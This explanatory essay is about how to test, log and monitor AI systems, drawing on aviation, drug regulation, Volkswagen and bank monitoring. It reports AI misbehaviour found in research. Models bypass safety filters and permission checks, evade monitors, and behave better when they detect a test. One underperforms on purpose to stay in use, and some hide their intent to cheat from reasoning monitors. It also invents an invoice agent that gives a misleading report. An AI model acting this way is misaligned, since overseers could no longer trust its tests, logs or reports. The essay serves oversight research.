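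Aviation regulators do not ask manufacturers to measure the failure rate of software. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting it because the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The standard instead requires more development work when a failure could do more harm. Software that could cause a catastrophe must meet 71 objectives covering planning, design reviews, coding and testing, compared with 26 for software whose failure would be minor.

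Regulators also restrict an aircraft to the speeds, weights, altitudes and weather allowed by its flight manual, so the manufacturer only needs evidence for conditions within those limits. Engineers can make a system easier to validate by keeping its design simple. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only if the system was designed to allow it, and that reliability calculations are practical only if few components interact. A large language model, with its billions of interacting weights, meets neither condition.

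Aviation can rely on certifying the development process partly because airliners have flown for decades with software developed this way, and that software has rarely caused crashes. AI training methods have no such record yet.

### How drug trials handle rare harms

Drug regulators accept that trials will miss rare harms. International guidelines suggest that about 1,500 people take a new drug for a long-term, non-life-threatening condition before approval. If none of them suffers a particular harm, it could still affect 1 patient in 500. After approval, regulators rely on reports from doctors and patients to find rarer harms.

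Trials before release can be too small to detect a rare harm. About 10,000 infants received RotaShield, a vaccine against the stomach virus rotavirus, in trials before its American approval in 1998. Doctors then began to report intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, and later estimates put the extra risk at roughly 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the expected number of extra cases in the trials was about one, and nobody could have told that case apart from those that occur anyway. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

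Researchers can sometimes predict a rare harm from a milder, more common sign. Some drugs destroy the liver in perhaps 1 patient in 10,000, too few to show up in an ordinary trial. But for every such patient, about ten others have blood tests showing both damaged liver cells and a liver failing to clear waste. Two unexplained cases like this among 1,500 patients are a strong warning, even if nobody in the trial has become seriously ill. This rule, called Hy's law after the physician Hyman Zimmerman, depends on decades of evidence linking the mild sign to the severe harm.

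### Why AI is in a weaker position

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. Drug companies can approximate this by recruiting patients with the disease, but no one has a representative list of what people will ask an AI system to do. In Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, another model played out scenarios from a list of about 2,100, largely handwritten, over about 4,100 sessions. The company warns that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret and are useful mainly for comparing models. It lists very long tasks, work alongside other AI agents, and languages other than English among the audit's blind spots.

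Testers can miss even a very frequent failure if they never try the situation in which it occurs. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some practice tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, and that training rewarded the model for getting past it. Anthropic built a test for this behaviour, and every production Claude model it tried, including models already on sale, looked for credentials in 100 per cent of the tasks. Earlier quality checks missed the problem partly because Anthropic ran them with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the loopholes.

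AI systems, unlike metal parts prone to fatigue, also face people who deliberately search for ways to make them fail. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep rewording the request until something works, and may then share the wording with thousands of others. A failure rate averaged over ordinary use is a poor measure of this risk. In one experiment, Anthropic told its models to carry out a harmful side task while being monitored, and ran an automated search for the instructions that best helped them avoid detection. The search markedly raised the success rate of almost every model, and Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in up to 22 per cent of attempts.

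The trials are rarely independent, either. Suppose a developer writes 3,000 scenarios and runs each one 1,000 times, for 3 million trials. If the scenario largely determines whether the model misbehaves, repeating it adds almost no information. The developer then has about 3,000 independent trials, and if none produces a breach, the result shows only that fewer than 1 scenario in 1,000 causes one.

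An AI system could in principle exploit an audit's small sample by deliberately misbehaving rarely. A model that misbehaved once in 100,000 uses would probably pass any audit of a few thousand sessions, yet misbehave often once millions of people were using it. Anthropic tested whether its models could deliberately act at a low rate by telling them to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, 1 per cent of the time. Mythos 5.1 took the action at a rate above zero but below the target when the prompt supplied a random string or a procedure for making one. When it had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples per setting. This is fairly good evidence that the model cannot yet hit a 1 per cent target unaided. But by the rule of three, 4,000 samples without the action cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 2,000, and Anthropic points out that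 a model acting more rarely than intended would be harder to catch.

Some misbehaviour in real use is rare enough that a small test could miss it. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's work with Mythos 5.1 found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. Even if the rate were exactly 0.01 per cent, a random sample of 4,100 responses would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no cases. The audit did better than a random sample would have because it concentrated on risky situations, and it also found the model bypassing approval steps. Choosing difficult scenarios is a good way to discover failures, but it does not measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

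### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

AI testers can measure how close a model came to a bad answer, an advantage that drug researchers lack. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so a tester can calculate, for example, that a certain prompt would produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts, without waiting for it to happen.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated the probability of a bad answer for each prompt in a modest sample, then ranked the prompts by that probability. The highest probabilities followed a regular pattern as the sample grew, much as the record flood on a river rises predictably with the number of years of measurements. The researchers extended this pattern to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. The forecasts worked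 for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemicals, across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested.

Like Hy's law, the method uses a measurable warning sign to predict a harm too rare to observe. With a thousandfold extrapolation, a test of 100,000 prompts could give some indication of the risk across 100 million. This assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the sample. The assumption fails if attackers invent a new kind of prompt, or if the model behaves differently because it detects the test.

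### When a model recognises the test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, and count the transcripts in which it mentions a test. In September 2025 Anthropic found such remarks, including "I think you're testing me", in about 13 per cent of automated test transcripts for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions*.

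Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any awareness it does not put into words. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* describes 32,000 runs on six models, in which some prompts carried cues that the conversation was an evaluation and others carried cues that it was real use. These cues predicted changes in the models' refusals better than anything in the reasoning text, although the author notes that the evidence is correlational. Different counts can also give conflicting results. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's safety report, Anthropic found more stated awareness than in other recent models, while the company's automated audit indicated the opposite.

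Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic uses a tool that translates the activity at a given word into an ordinary sentence. In one scenario, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months supporting a user who had come to depend on it, and it behaved well throughout. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading, but the translations repeatedly described the conversation as an exercise for a score. A model writes these translations and may get them wrong, so they are stronger evidence when they match a change in behaviour.

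The latest figures come from a judge model that scores each transcript from 1 to 10 after an investigator model has examined the tested model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a score of 6 or more means the tested model's awareness of being evaluated is connected to a concrete choice it made.

| Model | Share of transcripts | What Anthropic counted |
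|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | about 13% | Remarks about being tested |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | about 29% | Internal signs of awareness |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | Internal signs connected to a choice |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 35% | Internal signs connected to a choice |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | Internal signs connected to a choice |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | 43% | Internal signs connected to a choice |

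The last four figures use the same scale, so they can be compared. The first two count different things, so the table does not show that awareness has tripled since 2025.

Part of the cause is probably that developers train models by rewarding them on huge numbers of artificial tasks. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, researchers training a model not to scheme removed, early in the process, every example that mentioned a test, and the model's awareness of being tested still rose. The speaker expects the same at any developer that trains models this way. Anthropic's data on Mythos 5.1 fit this explanation less well. The model already showed awareness of a grader in most of its long coding exercises at the start of this stage of training, and the share hardly grew afterwards.

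### What awareness does to a clean result

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if the model behaves differently in real use. To find out whether it does, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns connected with this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated the audit. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two possible explanations from the company. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Or noticing that a request looks staged may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests. A similar experiment on Mythos Preview also increased cooperation with misuse, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings on that model.

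A more direct method is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting and obvious way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs with that line and 34 per cent without it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (53 per cent with it, 57 per cent without). peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task. Fable 5.2 also seemed almost perfectly honest on most of the other traps in peralice's benchmark, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw.

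Models that recognise a test do not always behave better. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark model named the testing groups Apollo and METR in its reasoning, described scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots", and still took covert actions. It also deliberately underperformed to stay in use. A bad result can therefore be misleading too, if a model does something in a scenario it takes to be fake that it would not do in a real one.

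The effect on the rule of three depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it always complies when it recognises a test, and recognises a random share, a, of the n trials. Only the other (1 − a)n trials count, so the limit rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − a)n). If a is 43 per cent, the new limit is about 5.3/n, and the tester could make up the difference by running 75 per cent more trials. But models are most likely to recognise the extreme, staged scenarios that testers build to provoke serious misbehaviour. If a model recognises all of those, running more of them will not show what it would do in a real case.

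Models' awareness of being tested has already affected the judgement of outside reviewers. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it thought this awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, and it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. *Claude Opus 4.8* argues against relying much on such a record, because the underlying risk grows with each new model until something goes wrong. The record is evidence against frequent and visible failures in Opus 4.6, but much weaker evidence against rare or hidden ones, and it was available only because the model was already on sale.

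cheema's complaint about the November figures is that Anthropic reports how often awareness shaped a choice, but hardly estimates whether the choice was better or worse as a result, or by how much. An auditor would need that estimate to correct a test score. The company could supply part of it by publishing each score twice, once as measured and once with awareness suppressed.

### Volkswagen and the road test

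Car regulators have dealt with a product that met emissions limits only during testing. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected the official laboratory test from signals such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

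More laboratory tests would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because its cars passed them. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable equipment. The two Volkswagens exceeded the limit by 5 to 35 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. The engineers were not looking for cheating, but the gap between the Volkswagens' road and laboratory results led California's regulator to run its own tests. It rejected the company's explanations, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The European Union has since added a road test to its approval procedure.

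Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to detect tests during training without anybody intending it, so a ban on defeat devices would not be enough. The remedy used for cars also applies to AI because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Testers measure the same behaviour in the laboratory and in ordinary use, and investigate any gap.

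For AI, the nearest equivalent before release is to test a new model on real work. A developer can take past conversations, remove personal details, and have the new model write the next reply. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described doing this with ChatGPT conversations. Among other things, they found GPT-5.1 using its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched the web. Developers can also build artificial tests that look like real work. Ivanov designed a set of these, called LURE, to detect scheming, and reports that models could not distinguish it from production data.

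Neither method fully reproduces real use. A tester can't let an agent delete a real customer's files, so the tools in a replayed task have to be simulated, and a model may detect the simulation. Anthropic bases audit sessions on real internal work only sparingly, partly because a session recorded with one model looks unnatural to the next. Old conversations contain few chances to do something catastrophic, so replaying them tests everyday honesty much better than behaviour in a rare emergency. An inspector should ask to choose the conversations, since a developer could leave out the difficult ones.

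### How aviation authorities treat machine learning

Aircraft makers want to use machine learning for tasks such as recognising a runway in a camera image. Under 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), an applicant first defines the conditions in which the system will work, such as the range of altitudes, light and weather. The applicant then shows that its training data cover those conditions, tests the finished model on data the developers kept separate, and provides a way to detect in flight when conditions fall outside those limits.

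In November 2025 EASA began to turn this guidance into formal rules with a public consultation on detailed specifications. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, have worked since 2019 on a joint process standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In a 2024 roadmap, the American FAA distinguished "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing as it operates. The FAA plans to start with learned AI. EASA's guidance and, initially, the joint standard also cover only models that no longer learn once they are in service.

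Aviation authorities prefer frozen models because a test result applies only to the weights that were tested. If a model kept learning in flight, the evidence in its certification file would describe an earlier version. Two aircraft of the same type would gradually behave differently, and after a crash investigators might be unable to reconstruct the model that had been running.

Engineers can sometimes prove how a small network with fixed weights will behave, instead of testing it on a sample of inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford did this for a prototype system that advises drones on avoiding collisions. The system had 45 networks of 300 artificial neurons each, and each network took only five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and that aircraft's speed. The researchers proved, for example, that certain networks would never give certain wrong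 advice anywhere in a defined range of inputs. Nobody can yet do the same for a model with billions of weights that accepts any text.

Most language models on sale are already frozen in the aviation sense, because their weights stay the same between updates, but they lack a defined range of conditions. A developer cannot list everything that people might ask a general chatbot. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices, however, can list the accounts and tools the agent may use and the sums it may pay, and have ordinary software block everything else. Testers then have much less to cover. Brundage and colleagues similarly want every audit finding to state the assumptions under which it holds. A finding about the invoice agent would then no longer apply if the company gave the agent access to email.

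## Records that an outsider can trust

An auditor checking whether the invoice agent kept to its limits usually arrives after the payments have gone out, and has to work from records. The company being audited normally makes and stores those records itself. The records are useful as evidence only if an outsider can tell who made each entry and when, and whether anyone has changed or removed it since.

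### What drug regulators ask of a record

Drug regulators sum up these conditions in the acronym ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a guidance document on manufacturing records, explains how the conditions apply to computers. An entry has to identify the person who did the work, so staff may not share a login that lets them change data. Chemists may not jot a result on scrap paper and copy it out later, and laboratory software should save its data after every step instead of at the end of a run.

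A printout often does not qualify as an original record. A reviewer can reprocess an infrared measurement from the instrument's electronic file, but a printout that shows only part of the spectrum may leave out signs of a contaminant. Records must also be complete. The FDA prohibits "testing into compliance", in which a laboratory tests sample after sample until one passes and keeps only the passing result.

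*Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), Part 11 of the FDA's regulations, contains the binding rules for electronic records. The software must keep an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who created, changed or deleted what. A change may not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record it describes. The 2018 guidance adds that anyone with the technical ability to alter files should be independent of the people responsible for their content.

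Companies complained that strict readings of Part 11 raised costs and discouraged new technology without much benefit to patients. The FDA acknowledged these complaints in guidance on the rule's scope, and in 2003 it said it would use discretion in enforcing several requirements, including the one on audit trails.

### How Ranbaxy's false records came to light

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, is the best-known case of a company falsifying such records. To find out how long a drug lasts, a manufacturer stores samples at a controlled temperature and humidity and tests them at set intervals. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary admitted giving the FDA false dates for these tests on several antibiotics, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. Staff had run some tests weeks or months after the reported dates, and others on the same day or a few days apart instead of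 months apart. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* adds that the company submitted test data for samples that did not exist.

The fraud began to come out in 2004, when World Health Organization inspectors found identical results for different patients in a contractor's tests of Ranbaxy's HIV medicines. Eban (2013), in *Dirty medicine*, recounts what followed. Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked a manager named Dinesh Thakur to compare the company's own data with what it had told regulators. Thakur's team found that the company had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000. Kumar told a committee of the board that more than 200 products in over 40 countries had some fabricated data, and resigned when the directors did not back him. Thakur left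 the next year and wrote to the FDA in August 2005. Much of what is reported about events inside the company comes from Thakur. A former company official disputes parts of his account, but Kumar confirmed what happened at the board meeting.

FDA inspectors had passed Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in December 2004. When they returned in February 2006, Thakur had told them where to look, and they found that staff routinely discarded raw data and that the storage chambers were full of samples with no logbook. They also tested Sotret, the company's acne drug, and it broke down long before its expiry date. The inspectors found these problems even though the agency had given almost three months' notice of the visit. Thakur had warned that senior managers were staying at the plants to produce the missing paperwork. His team had earlier heard of colleagues who forged a written procedure and aged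 it overnight in a steam room.

In May 2013 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay a $130 million fine, a $20 million forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, for a total of $500 million. Thakur received about $48.6 million of that total. Prosecutors charged no executives. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) says the company's press release placed the conduct several years in the past. Eban, however, found evidence that misconduct continued well into 2009.

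Inspectors accepted Ranbaxy's files when they had little else to compare them with. The company was caught through evidence its document writers did not control: a former manager, a chamber without a logbook and a pill the FDA could test for itself. An ALCOA record is therefore more convincing when an outsider can compare it with a record somebody else made.

### Storage that resists alteration

American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, must keep their main trading records for six years and their business messages for three. Until 2023, a firm that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that firms can now instead use a system with a full audit trail, from which an examiner can recreate any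 record that someone has changed or deleted. The eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* also requires a firm to be able to hand over any stored record immediately when an examiner asks.

Unalterable storage protects only the messages that reach it. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because its staff, including managers, had discussed business on personal phones and the firm had kept no copies. An AI agent could leave a similar gap if it can send messages or run programs through a channel that nobody logs.

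The physical design of an airliner's cockpit voice recorder helps protect its recordings. The FAA's installation rules (2014) require a backup supply that powers the recorder for about 10 minutes if all other power fails, a device that prevents erasure after a crash, and a way to check before take-off that the recorder works. No single electrical fault outside the recorder may disable both it and the separate flight data recorder.

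Cockpit voice recordings have often been too short. American recorders had to keep only the last two hours. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew low over two aircraft before climbing away. The recorder had overwritten the approach before the airline's officials learned how serious the event was. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites at least 14 other investigations since 2018 that were hampered by overwritten recordings. It raises the minimum to 25 hours on new aircraft, at an extra cost of no more than about $5,209 each. Companies in any industry need to keep records for longer than it usually takes to notice a problem.

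### One agent's task, entry by entry

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay a supplier. The log below is invented.

| Time | Event | What writes the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The clerk, logged in under her own name, asks the agent to pay invoice 1187 | The company's login system |
| 09:14:05 | The request goes to a numbered version of the model, with the company's standing instructions | A gateway between the agent and the model |
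| 09:14:31 | The agent opens an email that gives a new bank account for the supplier | The mail server |
| 09:15:10 | The agent replaces the supplier's account number | The accounting software, which keeps the old number |
| 09:15:12 | The agent pays €4,200 | The bank |
| 09:15:20 | The agent reports that it paid "the account on file" | The agent, with a copy at the gateway |

The agent's report is true but misleading, because the agent had changed the account on file ten seconds earlier. An auditor with only the report would see an ordinary payment, but an auditor with the whole log could see that the money may have gone to a fraudster who sent the email.

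To make the payment attributable, the log has to link it to the clerk, the exact model version and the specific run of the agent. If the agent logs in with the clerk's password, the bank's records will show that she made the payment herself. The agent therefore needs its own credentials, as does any other agent it delegates work to. The log must also include the email, because the clerk asked for the payment but the sender supplied the account number. A version number in the log doesn't prove which model ran, so other methods are needed to verify it.

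The log is legible if an outsider can follow it without the developer's help. That requires readable text, named tools and units on every figure. The entries are contemporaneous if each system writes its own entries as events happen, using a clock the agent cannot set. A summary the agent writes at the end of a long task may leave out a failed attempt, and may never be written if the agent crashes.

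Originality means keeping the model's full input and output, and every tool's reply. Customers often can't do this alone, because developers commonly show them only a summary of the model's reasoning and keep the full version. An auditor may therefore need records from both the customer and the developer. To check accuracy, the auditor can compare the agent's entries with the bank statement, which neither the agent nor its developer wrote.

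### Separating the logger from the agent

AI agents have already interfered with the systems meant to record them. METR concluded in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools they use to monitor agents as security-critical infrastructure. In the invoice example, the agent's actions should create new log entries, but the agent should have no permission to edit or delete entries, turn off logging or change the logging settings. Agents now write much of the software at AI companies, so any change an agent proposes to the logging code should also require a person's approval.

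Software can make later tampering visible with a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and altering one letter of the text produces a completely different code. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 1,000, the stored hash for entry 40 no longer matches, and correcting it means recalculating every later hash too. Somebody who controls the whole log could do that in seconds, so the company has to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. The outsider would then find out if the company rewrote any entry older than the last hash it handed over.

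A hash chain would not have stopped Ranbaxy from entering false test dates, and it can't reveal an action that nobody logged. A separate team inside the developer can guard against an agent that alters its log, but a dishonest company could direct both the team and the agent. To guard against that, an outside party must hold at least the hashes, and preferably also records from the banks, cloud providers and customers the agent dealt with. Screening the logs for breaches is a separate job that other software can do.

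### What AI law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring after sale. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Logs for these systems must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Makers and business users must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The technical file, which describes the system's design and testing, must be kept for ten years.

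These duties begin with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest, and they leave gaps. Paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the logging duties would probably not apply to the agent in the example. The rules for general-purpose models require documents about the model, but no log of what it does for each customer. Article 12 also does not ban altering a log, nor does it require anyone other than the maker or user to hold a copy.

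Six months is short by the standards of other industries. According to Corporate Crime Reporter, Ranbaxy knew in January 2003 that a batch of Sotret had failed a stability test, but the inspection that exposed the plant's problems came three years later. After a delay that long, a broker-dealer would still have its records, but the maker of a high-risk AI system could have deleted its logs long before.

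Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and an international committee has been drafting another, ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logs. Neither was finished at the end of 2025. The open-source project OpenTelemetry has published draft conventions for naming the fields in an agent's log, such as the model and the tool it called. Common names help an auditor compare logs from different companies, but they don't protect the entries from tampering.

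California's SB 53 imposes a narrower record-keeping duty. A developer may redact trade secrets and some other material from the documents it publishes, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves the developer's account of its policies and tests, though not a record of its models' daily activity.

### Written reasoning as a record

A model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, is more informative than most records of human work. A bank's files show which trades Jérôme Kerviel booked but not what he was thinking, and a cockpit recorder captures pilots' thoughts only when they say them aloud. In the invoice example, the reasoning might show whether the agent noticed that the new account number was suspicious.

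In March 2025, OpenAI researchers measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps to detect cheating. They had a weaker model monitor a more capable one that was learning to write code. The more capable model cheated in several ways, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass. The weaker model caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, but 60 per cent when it saw only the actions and answers.

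A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In a study published two months later, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. These hints were easy enough for a model to use without writing anything down. But later in 2025, Google DeepMind researchers found that models struggled to hide what they were doing when a task was too hard to finish without written steps.

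An auditor can therefore put more weight on reasoning that reveals a breach than on reasoning that looks innocent. If the agent writes that it will ignore the spending limit, and then does so, the text is strong evidence of why the breach happened. If the text never mentions the limit, the agent may have forgotten it or used information it did not write down.

### How training can spoil the reasoning

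A developer can damage this evidence by rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good. The OpenAI researchers penalised their model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed it, so the software monitoring that reasoning missed most cases. In July 2025 more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations called the chance to read models' reasoning valuable but fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training choices affect it.

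This can happen by accident. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given the scoring software access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8 per cent of its reinforcement learning episodes. The harm is hard to measure because a model that had learned to write cleaner reasoning would look much like one that behaved better.

Other evidence is more reassuring. OpenAI found in December 2025 that reinforcement learning at its current scale had not noticeably made reasoning less useful for monitoring. In 2026 Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues asked models to control what they wrote in their reasoning, for example by working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9 per cent when the instruction applied to its final answer. Models of that generation were bad at censoring their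 reasoning on request, but they might still learn to do it if training rewarded it, as OpenAI's model had.

Regulators could make the problem worse. If they fined a developer whenever a model's reasoning contained a bad intention, the easiest way to comply would be to train the model not to write such intentions down. Aviation limits the use of cockpit recordings partly for a similar reason, since pilots might speak less freely if they expected to be punished for their words. According to the eCFR's *Cockpit voice recorders*, the FAA does not use a recording in any civil penalty or certificate action. An AI regulator could penalise the harmful action and the failure to keep the reasoning, but not the contents of the reasoning. It could also require developers to record every training run in which the scoring software had access to the reasoning, so that an auditor knows how far to trust the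 reasoning.

### Privacy and the cost of storage

Text is cheap to store. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion prompts a day. Assuming 8 kilobytes for each prompt, its answer and any reasoning, that is 20 terabytes a day, or about 3.7 million gigabytes over six months. Storing that much text would cost roughly $73,000 a month at a monthly rate of 2 cents per gigabyte. Agents produce much longer records, but even a hundred times as much text would cost about $7 million a month, which is small compared with the cost of running models on that scale.

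Recording the internal activity of a model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers in each would take about 2 megabytes for every word or part of a word, half a million times the size of the text itself. A developer can avoid storing this activity if it keeps the exact weights and the full text, because running the text through the weights again reproduces the activity almost exactly. If the developer deleted an old model's weights, it could no longer do this for any of that model's logs.

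Privacy is the more serious objection. Logs of an agent's work can contain medical questions, passwords and other people's letters, and a large archive is an attractive target for thieves. In May 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises. Its ongoing duty to keep such conversations ended that September. Pilots' unions raised similar objections to the 25-hour recorder. Air Data News' *FAA mandates 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new aircraft* reports that the FAA pointed to existing limits on the use of recordings, but acknowledged continuing concern about what happens once the recordings go back to the airlines.

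Regulators can reduce the conflict by setting different retention periods for different records. A developer could keep the full text of ordinary conversations for a few months and of high-risk agent tasks for several years. It could encrypt this archive and log every access to it separately. It could keep the hashes much longer, because a properly made hash does not reveal the text. If a dispute arose after the developer had deleted its copy, the customer could produce its own, and an investigator could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered it.

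## Watching AI systems in use

A log can reveal a breach only if somebody looks through it, and a widely used agent produces far more text than people can read. Banks have the same problem with payments, so they use software to pick out the few transactions that staff should examine. AI developers have begun to use automated monitors in much the same way. These programs, often AI models themselves, screen a system's activity for breaches.

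### How banks look for money laundering

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The duty covers transactions of $5,000 or more, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). A bank must report one if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. It generally has 30 days to do so.

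Monitoring software compares transactions with scenarios, which are patterns that investigators associate with crime. One scenario might be a personal account receiving at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. Another might be cash deposits in one region followed quickly by withdrawals in another. Some banks also use statistical models that compare each customer's behaviour with their past behaviour. A match raises an alert. An analyst reads the account's history and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who decides whether to file a report.

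Most alerts are false. A paper published by Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, calls the available figures "dismal". It puts false positives at about 70 to 95 per cent of alerts, and says that 2 to 10 per cent of alerts become reports. Police can immediately use fewer than 10 per cent of those reports. On these figures, 1,000 alerts produce 20 to 100 reports, and police can immediately use fewer than 10 of them. In its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, says it wants regulators to judge banks partly on how useful their information is to government agencies.

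### What TD Bank did not screen

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme. It agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties under the plea. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank did not monitor 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

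FinCEN describes how the gap lasted so long, although the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings beyond its guilty plea. In 2012, staff proposed a scenario for monitoring domestic electronic transfers, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal review recorded in 2017 that nobody was monitoring these transfers. Later reviews wrongly reported that the software covered them, when it covered only the small share of electronic transfers that crossed borders. The bank never tested which kinds of transaction the software was screening.

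Other payments went through scenarios that could hardly ever raise an alert. The bank applied its rule about $10,000 in five days to Zelle, a phone payment service with limits of $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month.

Alerts cost money because people have to read them. In 2018 TD Bank had a backlog of more than 70,000. When staff wanted to update the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase false positives, so staff could take countries off the list but not add any. The bank also dropped a plan to include Zelle in some scenarios for terrorist financing because it would have raised too many alerts. It later compared its old software with a replacement that screened far more, and estimated that the replacement would require almost three times as many staff.

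### How airlines monitor flights

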